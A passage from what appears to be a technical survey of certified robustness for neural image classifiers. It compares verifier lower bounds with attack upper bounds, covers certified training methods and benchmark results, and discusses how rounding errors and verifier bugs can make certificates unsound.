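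### What this implies for the gaps of 10 to 20

On some fully connected networks, Fast-Lin and CROWN left the attack distance 10 to 20 times the certified one. The competition and the SDP-CROWN tests use preset radii, so they don't give a gap ratio for those networks, and it is still unknown how much α,β-CROWN would narrow their intervals.

The closest match in the competition is the set of classifiers with seven fully connected layers of 250 neurons. The six tools that entered each proved between 19 and 22 of its 180 instances. The best tool's combined techniques settled 85% of the instances, mostly by finding counterexamples, and left 27 open. Two of the three methods used to train these networks were also meant to make verification easier, unlike the training of the 2018 networks.

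To reduce the four-layer MNIST network's ratio to 2 with the attack distance unchanged, a verifier would have to prove robustness at 6.5 times CROWN's radius, where many more neurons are unstable. In the example with 20 copies, the number of cases grows quickly over a much smaller increase in radius. The gap has very likely narrowed somewhat since 2018, but there is no good evidence that the ratios on such networks have fallen to 2.

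SDP-CROWN removes one known source of looseness in ℓ2, where Fast-Lin's ratios on the same networks reached 18.5. Its published tests cover only networks with small Lipschitz bounds. The product of operator norms gives far weaker certificates on the networks from 2018, and the tests don't show how much of the ℓ2 gap SDP-CROWN would close there.

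## Networks built to be easy to certify

The width of the interval depends on the network as well as the verifier. Certified training adds a certificate to the training objective, so gradient descent changes the weights until a fast verifier can prove the network robust.

### Training against a bound

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is near zero when the correct class leads by a wide margin. With one rival class and margin m, the loss is ln(1 + e^−m). Certified training replaces m with a proven lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation budget. If an image has a margin of 3 but a proven bound of −1, its ordinary loss is 0.05, so it has little effect on the weights in ordinary training. Its certified loss is 1.31, so certified training keeps adjusting the weights until the bound rises.

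Since the loss falls as the margin rises,

loss at an attack's example ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified loss.

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, and certified training the right-hand side.

Wong and Kolter trained networks on their dual bound, which gives the same numbers as Fast-Lin. Any values of the dual variables give a valid bound, so they set those variables by a formula, which made the bound a function of the weights that gradient descent can optimize. In Tjeng and colleagues' comparison, networks trained this way had far fewer possibly unstable neurons than adversarially trained networks. This training also gave the narrow intervals that Salman and colleagues measured on MNIST.

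Most later methods use interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps only a range for each neuron. If the inputs to a layer with weights W and biases b have ranges with centre c and radius δ, its outputs before the ReLU have ranges with centre Wc + b and radius |W|δ, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then sets any negative end of a range to zero.

On the two-neuron network, with margin 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), IBP proves a margin of 1 − 4ε and certifies a distance of 1/4, half the true minimal distance. When both neurons are on, the two x₂ terms cancel, but IBP counts both as reducing the margin. If training sets the weights on x₂ to zero, the margin becomes 1 − 2·ReLU(x₁). The minimal distance is still 1/2, and IBP now certifies the full 1/2. But the network can no longer respond to x₂, so clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) falls if some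 images need x₂ to be classified correctly.

The IBP loss in effect penalizes the absolute size of every weight. It also favors neurons that stay off over the whole region, because their output range is just the value 0 and adds nothing to later ranges. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, found that certified networks have sparser activations.

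### Why the loosest bound trains best

IBP gives looser bounds than Fast-Lin or CROWN, but training with it gives better certified accuracy. One explanation, which Melis and colleagues credit to Jovanović and colleagues, is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise.

CROWN's rule for the lower line shows how this can happen. Take the margin 1 − 2x + ReLU(x + b) at radius 0.4 around x = 0. The ReLU's input ranges from b − 0.4 to b + 0.4, so CROWN uses slope 1 if b ≥ 0 and slope 0 if b < 0. At b = 0 it proves a margin of 0.6, and just below zero it proves only 0.2, although the network has hardly changed. For b slightly below zero, the bound's gradient with respect to b is zero, even though a tiny increase in b would triple the bound. IBP proves 0.2 on both sides. Fast-Lin's slopes change continuously, so Wong and Kolter's training avoids this particular jump,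 but it needs a pass back to the pixels from every layer, while IBP needs only about two forward passes.

As a compromise, CROWN-IBP computes the hidden neurons' ranges with IBP and uses CROWN only for the final bound. It can shift towards pure IBP as training proceeds.

IBP works less well in deep networks because the error in its ranges can grow with each layer. If every layer doubled the error, seven layers would multiply it by 128. Training at the full radius from the start can therefore be unstable, so practitioners increase the radius gradually from zero. They also use initial weights and a penalty, proposed by Shi and colleagues in 2021, that keep the ranges from growing with depth early in training.

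### Losses that mix an attack with a certificate

Training purely with interval bound propagation (IBP) constrains the weights so strongly that clean accuracy suffers. Attacks underestimate the worst-case loss and IBP overestimates it, so recent methods train on a loss between the two.

SABR first runs PGD to find a point in the region with a low margin, then applies IBP only to a small box containing that point. At radius 0.4, the true worst margin of the two-neuron network is 0.2, and IBP over the whole region gives −0.6. Suppose PGD finds the point (0.4, 0) and SABR uses a box of radius 0.1, centred on (0.3, 0) so that it stays inside the region. Each ReLU is then at most 0.5, and the bound is 0, which is much closer to the true worst margin.

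MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses,

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss.

*TAPS* (2023) trains with IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, so that IBP's overestimate of the worst-case loss and PGD's underestimate partly cancel. It had higher clean and certified accuracy than plain IBP in every setting tested.

None of these mixed losses is a valid bound on the worst-case loss, because each leaves out part of the region or gives it less weight. The certificates are still valid because, after training, a sound verifier such as α,β-CROWN checks the network over the full region, and certified accuracy counts only the inputs it proves robust.

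AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, changes the attack half of the mixture. A teacher network trains on adversarial examples. A second network then learns to give attacked images the probabilities that the teacher gives clean ones, while an IBP loss keeps it certifiable. Melis and colleagues varied the IBP weight between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As the weight fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

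### Adversarial training without a certificate

Adversarial training can raise L even though its loss contains no certificate. In an early measurement, Weng and colleagues ran Fast-Lin on a digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on adversarial examples with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The table compares this network with one of the same architecture that received standard training.

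| Target class | L, ordinary | U, ordinary | L, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second most probable | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.147 |
| Random | 0.022 | 0.148 | 0.173 |
| Least likely | 0.024 | 0.178 | 0.201 |

The average certified radius grew about eightfold. More importantly, it exceeds the attack distance on the ordinary network for all three targets. For random targets, the average r* is at least 0.173 for the adversarially trained network and at most 0.148 for the ordinary one. Attacks alone could not have established this difference, because the attack might have failed more often on the defended network. However, the averages may not come from exactly the same images, since Weng and colleagues' two figures for the ordinary network's L differ slightly in the fourth digit.

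With four layers, L rose from 0.0082 to 0.112, a factor of nearly 14. The new bound is still below the ordinary network's attack distance of 0.130, so the bounds do not prove that the four-layer network became more robust. Without attack distances for the defended networks, their gap ratios can't be calculated either.

The effect may not carry over to deeper networks. Mao and colleagues trained CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network, on MNIST with PGD examples at a perturbation budget of 0.1. It kept 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

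### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

Another approach is to build the certificate into the architecture. If a change of size d in the input can change the vector of scores by at most K·d, the network has Lipschitz constant K. In ℓ2, the difference between two scores then changes by at most √2·K·d, so

L = margin / (√2·K).

Computing this takes one forward pass. Brau and colleagues survey ways to keep K at 1. Keeping every layer's constant at 1 is enough, because the constants multiply. An orthogonal weight matrix, such as a rotation, achieves this because it preserves Euclidean length. One method stores unconstrained numbers in a matrix θ and uses exp(θ − θᵀ), which is always orthogonal, as the weight matrix. For two neurons, this is a rotation by an angle that training can choose freely. Other methods penalise weights that are not orthogonal, or use an optimiser that moves only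 among orthogonal matrices.

Even when the Lipschitz constant K is known, training must widen the margins to give a large certified radius. A common loss is zero when the margin exceeds √2·K·ε, where ε is the target radius, and grows as the margin falls below that threshold. In Brau and colleagues' example, an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at a CIFAR-10 image, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 is enough to reduce it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of 0.24 at the same image, which requires a margin of only about 0.34.

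L equals r* only if the margin falls at the maximum rate all the way to the nearest boundary. The two-neuron network happens to meet this condition in ℓ2. Both of its layers have operator norm √2, so the margin can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, and the certificate is 1/2, which equals r*. Bound propagation certified only 0.414 in the same case. If the margin fell at half the maximum rate on average, r* would be twice L, and the gap would remain even with a perfect attack.

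The best evidence on trained networks of the gap between attacks and this kind of certificate comes from Chiu and colleagues, who compared the two on nine networks trained to have small Lipschitz bounds. The share of images that survived PGD was 7 to 26.5 percentage points higher than the share certified by the product of operator norms. SDP-CROWN certified up to 16.5 points more than the product did, so much of the gap came from the looseness of the product bound. These figures are shares of images at one radius, not distances, and the gap may be smaller for networks built from orthogonal layers.

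The certificate also depends on computing K accurately. A common routine, the power method, approaches a matrix's operator norm from below. If it stops at 0.8 when the true norm is 1, the certified radius is 25% too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration by Tobler and colleagues in which such flaws let a program certify 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 on a model with many adversarial examples inside that radius.

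### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy with an existing network, and returns the most common class. If the top two classes have probabilities p and p′ under noise of standard deviation σ, no ℓ2 change smaller than (σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p) − Ψ⁻¹(p′)) can change the most likely class, where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. The certificate is probabilistic because p and p′ are estimated by sampling. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original network might have an adversarial example at distance 0.01. An upper bound U from attacking the original network and a lower bound L certified for the smoothed one therefore do not bound the same distance, and U could even be smaller than L.

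### The best results on CIFAR-10

The table gives recent ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10. All the networks use the CNN7 architecture except SortNet, which is a 1-Lipschitz network without ReLUs. A dash means the comparison did not include an attack. CC-DIST, a method by De Palma, also trains with a teacher but matches the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities.

| Budget | Training | Clean | Survives attack | Certified | Figures from |
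|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | Mao and colleagues |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| 2/255 | CC-DIST | 81.55% | – | 64.60% | Melis and colleagues |
| 2/255 | SABR, retuned | 81.96% | – | 64.11% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (EDAC) | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0% | Mao and colleagues |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% | Melis and colleagues |
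| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| 8/255 | CC-DIST | 55.13% | – | 35.52% | Melis and colleagues |
| 8/255 | IBP, retuned | 50.98% | – | 35.35% | Kaulen and colleagues |

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) produced the retuned figures in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They searched each method's settings automatically and kept every network that no other beat on both clean and certified accuracy. Older methods, when well tuned, did better than their published results. At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely changed since IBP, and the differences between methods are modest.

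Differences of a few tenths of a point in certified accuracy mean little. Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, as is common, and the results were almost always worse when they used separate images instead. They conclude that published figures overstate how well these networks do on new data. Results also vary between repeated evaluations. Melis and colleagues report both 65.08% and 65.20% for AD-CERT at 2/255.

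More verifier time would probably change little for these networks. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the set of best networks stayed the same, and the total time for SABR at 2/255 fell from 1,585 hours to 227.

The best adversarially trained model of any size does far better under attack than the networks in the table. Brau and colleagues cite 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a model trained on 300 million generated images. They give no norm or radius, but the figure very probably refers to the usual benchmark, ℓ∞ at 8/255. It is about twice AD-CERT's accuracy under attack at that radius. The amount of training data explains some of the difference, since generated images have also raised the certified accuracy of Lipschitz-bounded networks by up to 8 points. The 74% is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, and there is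 no comparable lower bound.

### A narrow interval is not the same as robustness

Mao and colleagues tuned six certified training methods, which aim for a tight certificate, on CNN7 at 2/255. They attacked the resulting networks with PGD combined with the verifier's own search for counterexamples.

| Training | Clean | Survives attack | Certified | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11 |
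| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.28% | 57.11% | 0.17 |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 62.62% | 61.27% | 1.35 |
| STAPS (TAPS with SABR's small box) | 77.05% | 66.09% | 64.21% | 1.88 |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 1.95 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 3.28 |

The IBP network has the narrowest range and is the least robust. Its true robust accuracy at this budget is at most 56.10%. The MTL-IBP network's range is thirty times as wide, but its true robust accuracy is at least 64.41%, so it is provably more robust.

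Much of the improvement over IBP comes from classifying more images correctly. The IBP network certifies 83% of the images it gets right, and AD-CERT certifies 82%.

An ordinarily trained CNN7 reaches 91.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, PGD training lowers this by 2.6 points and AD-CERT by another 9.5. At 8/255, PGD training lowers it by 12.6 points and AD-CERT by another 25. Accuracy under attack at 8/255 is no lower with AD-CERT (36.69%) than with PGD training (35.93%). On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, AD-CERT's clean accuracy is only 0.6 points below its teacher's.

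The interval between L and U can also be narrow when both are very close to zero. For a linear classifier, r* in ℓ∞ is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights, so L, r* and U can all be equal, which gives a gap ratio of 1. If the margin is 1 and each of 3,072 weights has absolute value 0.5, r* is 1/1,536, about a sixth of one brightness step in an image file. A network with L = 0.01 and U = 0.05 has a gap ratio of 5, but its minimal distance is at least 15 times that of the linear classifier.

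## What the interval permits one to claim

L and U each support some claims on their own. Other claims need both bounds, and some need evidence from outside the interval.

| Claim | What establishes it |
|---|---|
| No change smaller than d alters the decision at this image | L ≥ d |
| Some change of size d or less alters it | U ≤ d |
| The attack and the certificate are each within a factor k of r* | U/L ≤ k |
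| Model A has a larger r* than model B at this image | L of A > U of B |
| At least a share p of the test images is truly robust at the budget | certified accuracy ≥ p |
| At most a share p is | accuracy under attack ≤ p |
| A has higher true robust accuracy than B on this test set at the budget | certified accuracy of A > accuracy under attack of B |

When r* is known only to lie between L and U, the safest single estimate is the geometric mean √(LU). It is off by a factor of at most √(U/L), and any other estimate could be off by more. On the four-layer MNIST network from 2018, CROWN's average L is 0.010 and the average U is 0.130. The geometric mean is 0.036, which could be too small or too large by a factor of 3.6.

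The last three rows of the table apply only to the tested images. Chiu and colleagues certified 49% of 200 CIFAR-10 images on one of their networks. If those images are a random sample, the certified share among new images of the same kind could plausibly be between 42% and 56%.

### Comparing two models

Suppose that, for one image, model A has L = 0.02 and U = 0.10, and model B has L = 0.04 and U = 0.08. Ranking the models by L would put B first, while ranking them by U would put A first. The true distances could be 0.09 for A and 0.05 for B, or 0.03 for A and 0.07 for B, so the intervals don't determine which model is more robust for that image.

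Either ranking could also change without any change to the models. A slower verifier might raise A's L to 0.05 and put A ahead on certificates, and a few more random restarts might lower A's U to 0.06 and put A behind on attacks. The problem remains even if both models are tested with the same verifier and attack, because certified training produces networks that suit fast verifiers, and gradient masking can weaken an attack on one network much more than on the other.

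As a real example, Ladner and colleagues describe six networks from the 2026 verification competition, all trained with MTL-IBP. Three are the usual CNN7 size and three have wider layers. α,β-CROWN ran on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The lower end of each range below is the certified accuracy, and the upper end also counts the images on which the verifier timed out.

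| Data and budget | Network | Certified | Timed out | Range for true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
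| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs. At 2/255, the smaller network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wide network has more than twice as many undecided images. If all of those images are robust, the wide network is better by two points. A table of certified accuracies without the timeouts would not show this.

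### What a failed attack establishes

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* that a strong attack's failure does not show that a model is robust, because a failed search for one point does not prove a statement about every point. Their Proposition 6.1 formalizes this for an attack that tries N points in a region and declares the model safe if none of them is a violation. For some unsafe models, the attack declares the model safe with a probability as close to 1 as one likes.

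The proof uses the interval from 0 to 1 and a function that violates the requirement only on a small part of total length v. If the attack picks N points independently and uniformly, they all miss that part with probability (1 − v)^N. With 1,000 points and v = 1/100,000, that probability is about 99%.

The proposition's wording also includes attacks that choose each point based on earlier ones, which the proof does not cover. Read literally, it even includes an exact solver that computes the worst point from the weights, and it is false for such a solver.

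The result holds for adaptive attacks that see only the model's outputs and gradients. If the interval is divided into 100,000 equal pieces, an attack that tries 1,000 points on a model whose margin is 1 everywhere visits at most 1,000 of them, so there is a piece that it visits with a probability of at most 1%. Three ReLUs can add a V-shaped dip inside that piece that takes the margin below zero. Until the attack lands in the dip, every output and gradient is the same as before, so it chooses its points in the same way and misses the dip with a probability of at least 99%.

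Gokavarapu and colleagues also name the missing assumption, which is that either the set of violations has some minimum size or the search provably covers the region. A limit on the slope can provide such coverage. If the margin falls by at most 100 per unit and is at least 1 at points spaced 0.01 apart, no input is more than 0.005 from a tested point, so the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere. This limit rules out the V-shaped dip, which would need a slope above 200,000. Such a grid is infeasible for images, because even two values for each of 784 pixels gives about 10²³⁶ points.

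Trained networks can have pockets of this kind too. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks on random data. They trained each network to misclassify one planted point near each of ten inputs and to resist PGD elsewhere. AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps both missed 206 of the 260 planted points.

The pockets seem to be very small. On one network with 25 input values, the planted points were on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified input, while the region extended 0.5 in each direction. A cube extending 0.00026 in each direction would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the region.

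These networks were built to defeat attacks, so they show that such pockets are possible but not how common they are. Zhou and colleagues also placed every planted point within 2% of the region's edge, so an attack that misses one at the budget might still succeed at a slightly larger radius. Its error in distance would then be small.

### Attacks as estimates

The fraction of allowed perturbations that are adversarial is a poor guide to whether a gradient attack can find one. Take a linear classifier with 784 weights of equal absolute size and an ℓ∞ budget 10% above r*. A random perturbation fools it only if the pixel changes, counted in the harmful direction, average at least 91% of the budget. The chance of that is below 10⁻¹⁴⁰, so random sampling would in practice never find an adversarial example. A single signed-gradient step finds one because it moves every pixel by the full budget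 in the harmful direction.

The strength of a failed attack as evidence therefore depends on how well the attack does on similar networks, which exact solvers have measured for small networks. On average, attacks overestimated r* in ℓ∞ by 2% to 19%, while Fast-Lin's certificate was too small by a factor of 2.5 to 3. So on plain ReLU classifiers with no sign of gradient masking, U is the better point estimate of r*.

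On the two toy digit classifiers, the attack overestimated the minimal distance by a factor of 1.04 to 1.19. Dividing the average U for the four-layer MNIST network by these factors gives an estimate of 0.109 to 0.125, about three times the geometric mean of the bounds. This assumes that the attack does as well on layers of 1,024 neurons as on layers of 20, which nobody has checked. An honest report would give the proven range, 0.010 to 0.130, and then the estimate with its assumption.

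The estimate is weaker for a single image. In Carlini and colleagues' exact comparison, the nearest adversarial example was sometimes almost half as far away as the attack had reported. Only L gives a distance within which a particular decision is safe.

### Certificates and security

A correct certificate can still be of little use against a real attacker if its radius is too small. On the CIFAR-10 networks from 2018, the certified radii were less than one brightness step. But if the verifier is correct, no later attack can overturn its result. This matters because, as Brau and colleagues point out, many defences looked robust until someone improved the attack.

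Another complaint is that a norm ball covers only small changes to each pixel, whereas an attacker may be able to rotate an object, put a sticker on it or photograph it from another angle. Verifiers can handle other sets of inputs, and several benchmarks in the 2026 competition use them. In one, a generative network produces sheared versions of an image, and the verifier must show that a digit classifier labels all of them correctly. Six tools settled all 72 instances. The proofs cover only images the generative network can produce, so they apply to real shearing only as far as the network models it accurately.

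Other examples are less impressive. The camera-movement instances allow shifts on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. In the text instances, each region is the smallest box containing the numerical representations of a sentence and a set of generated rewordings. The box probably contains many points that correspond to no sentence, and it may leave out other rewordings.

Certified accuracy is an average over test images, but an attacker may be able to choose which image to alter. If 65% of images are certified, she can pick from the other 35%. A system could compute a certificate for each new input as it arrives, but the correct label is unknown, so the certificate shows only that the decision is stable. According to Brau and colleagues, certifying correctness would need some form of ground truth at run time, and no current method comes close.

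Gokavarapu and colleagues prove that when inputs in use differ from the test data, the average loss rises by at most ρK. Here ρ limits how far inputs must move, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one, and K is a proven limit on how fast the loss changes with the input. The theorem assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. It also needs a K that holds everywhere, and for deep networks such a K is often too large for the bound to be useful.

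A certificate settles a security question only if the attacker is limited to the changes it covers. It could cover small digital changes to an image someone else chose, but much of what an attacker can do to a physical object would fall outside it.

### When a reported L exceeds U

Since L ≤ r* ≤ U, a reported L above the reported U means that one of the numbers is wrong or that they measure different things. Mismatched conventions are the easiest explanation to check.

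Preprocessing is one reason the two bounds may be in different units. If a program divides pixel values by 0.25 before they reach the network, a certified lower bound of 0.06 at the network's input is only 0.015 in pixel units. It therefore does not contradict an attack that succeeds with a pixel change of 0.02.

Target classes can cause the same confusion. In the first section's example, a certificate excluded "truck" up to 0.06 and "dog" only up to 0.05. If a paper reports L = 0.06 for a random target of "truck", an untargeted attack could still find an input classified as "dog" at 0.055 without contradicting that bound. The lower and upper bounds must also use the same norm and the same limits on pixel values.

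If the conventions agree, the next step is to rerun the network on the adversarial example and measure its distance from the original input. If the error recurs and the distance is within L, the certificate is false for that implementation.

Rounding errors can make a certificate false. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked networks that the exact verifier MIPVerify had declared robust at particular images. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, so that some permitted perturbation of the dimmed image left a margin of almost zero. They then altered the perturbed image by random amounts of about 10⁻⁷ until rounding errors flipped the network's decision.

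This succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of computing the network's convolutions. It succeeded on 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images against the method with the largest rounding errors, a fast algorithm for graphics processors.

The dimmed images are artificial, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images. A loose certificate has some protection against false certification. CROWN certified 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed versions, so it did not falsely certify any of the dimmed ones.

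That protection disappears if an attacker supplies the network. Jia and Rinard built one with two scores, a constant 10⁻⁷ and the output of a ReLU whose input is never positive in exact arithmetic. CROWN proved that the constant was always the larger score. But when the network ran, rounding pushed the ReLU's output above 10⁻⁷ for some inputs, and the decision changed. Multiplying both scores by 10⁷ would make the difference between them ordinary in size. Jia and Rinard warn against proving a radius of 0.1 and claiming 0.09999 as a safety allowance, since the allowance guarantees nothing when a network can be built to magnify rounding errors by any amount.

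*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that doing the proof in exact arithmetic would not solve the problem, because verifiers analyse the network on paper and the network that actually runs is a different function. For example, the exact value of the margin (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴) − 0.5 is 0.5. A computer working from left to right in single precision cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, so it computes the bracket as 0 and the margin as −0.5. If it subtracts before adding 1, the margin is 0.5.

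Szász and colleagues used rounding error to build networks with hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular precision or order of operations. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The danger is greatest when someone certifies a model from an untrusted supplier. For ordinary networks, rounding probably matters only when L is almost equal to r*. Fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, is one way to avoid the problem.

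Ordinary programming errors can be much larger. Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on their 206 planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each declared ten of those inputs safe when they split on neurons. Both relied on a library that assumed an average-pooling layer's stride equals its window width, and it silently gave wrong bounds when the two differed. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, made 29 false claims whose cause remains unknown.

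Attacks had failed on all these inputs, so the false L was below U and nothing looked wrong. Competitions normally catch a false proof when another tool finds a counterexample, so they can miss one in the same way. In 2023 Marabou reported every vision-transformer instance as safe, and no other tool could refute it. The organisers later found that the proofs were unsound.

The hidden counterexamples in the 2025 competition were based on Zhou and colleagues' work. The 2026 version of that set has 60 instances and also includes safe ones, and five tools each proved 14 instances safe. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this set and α,β-CROWN one, while Vibecheck, PyRAT and CORA received none. Tools can also be penalized for reporting a violation without a valid counterexample, so these nine penalties need not all be for false proofs. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers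 to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### What a paper should report

- L and U for every input, with the adversarial examples themselves, so that others can check U and compute any summary they prefer.
- The norm, the units in which the radii are measured, and whether altered images must have valid pixel values.
- The target convention (untargeted, random, runner-up or least likely class) and the treatment of inputs that the network misclassifies to begin with.
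- The verifier's name, version and numerical precision, its time limit per input, and the number of inputs it left unresolved.
- The attacks used, with their losses, steps and restarts, and whether the distances were still falling when the runs ended.
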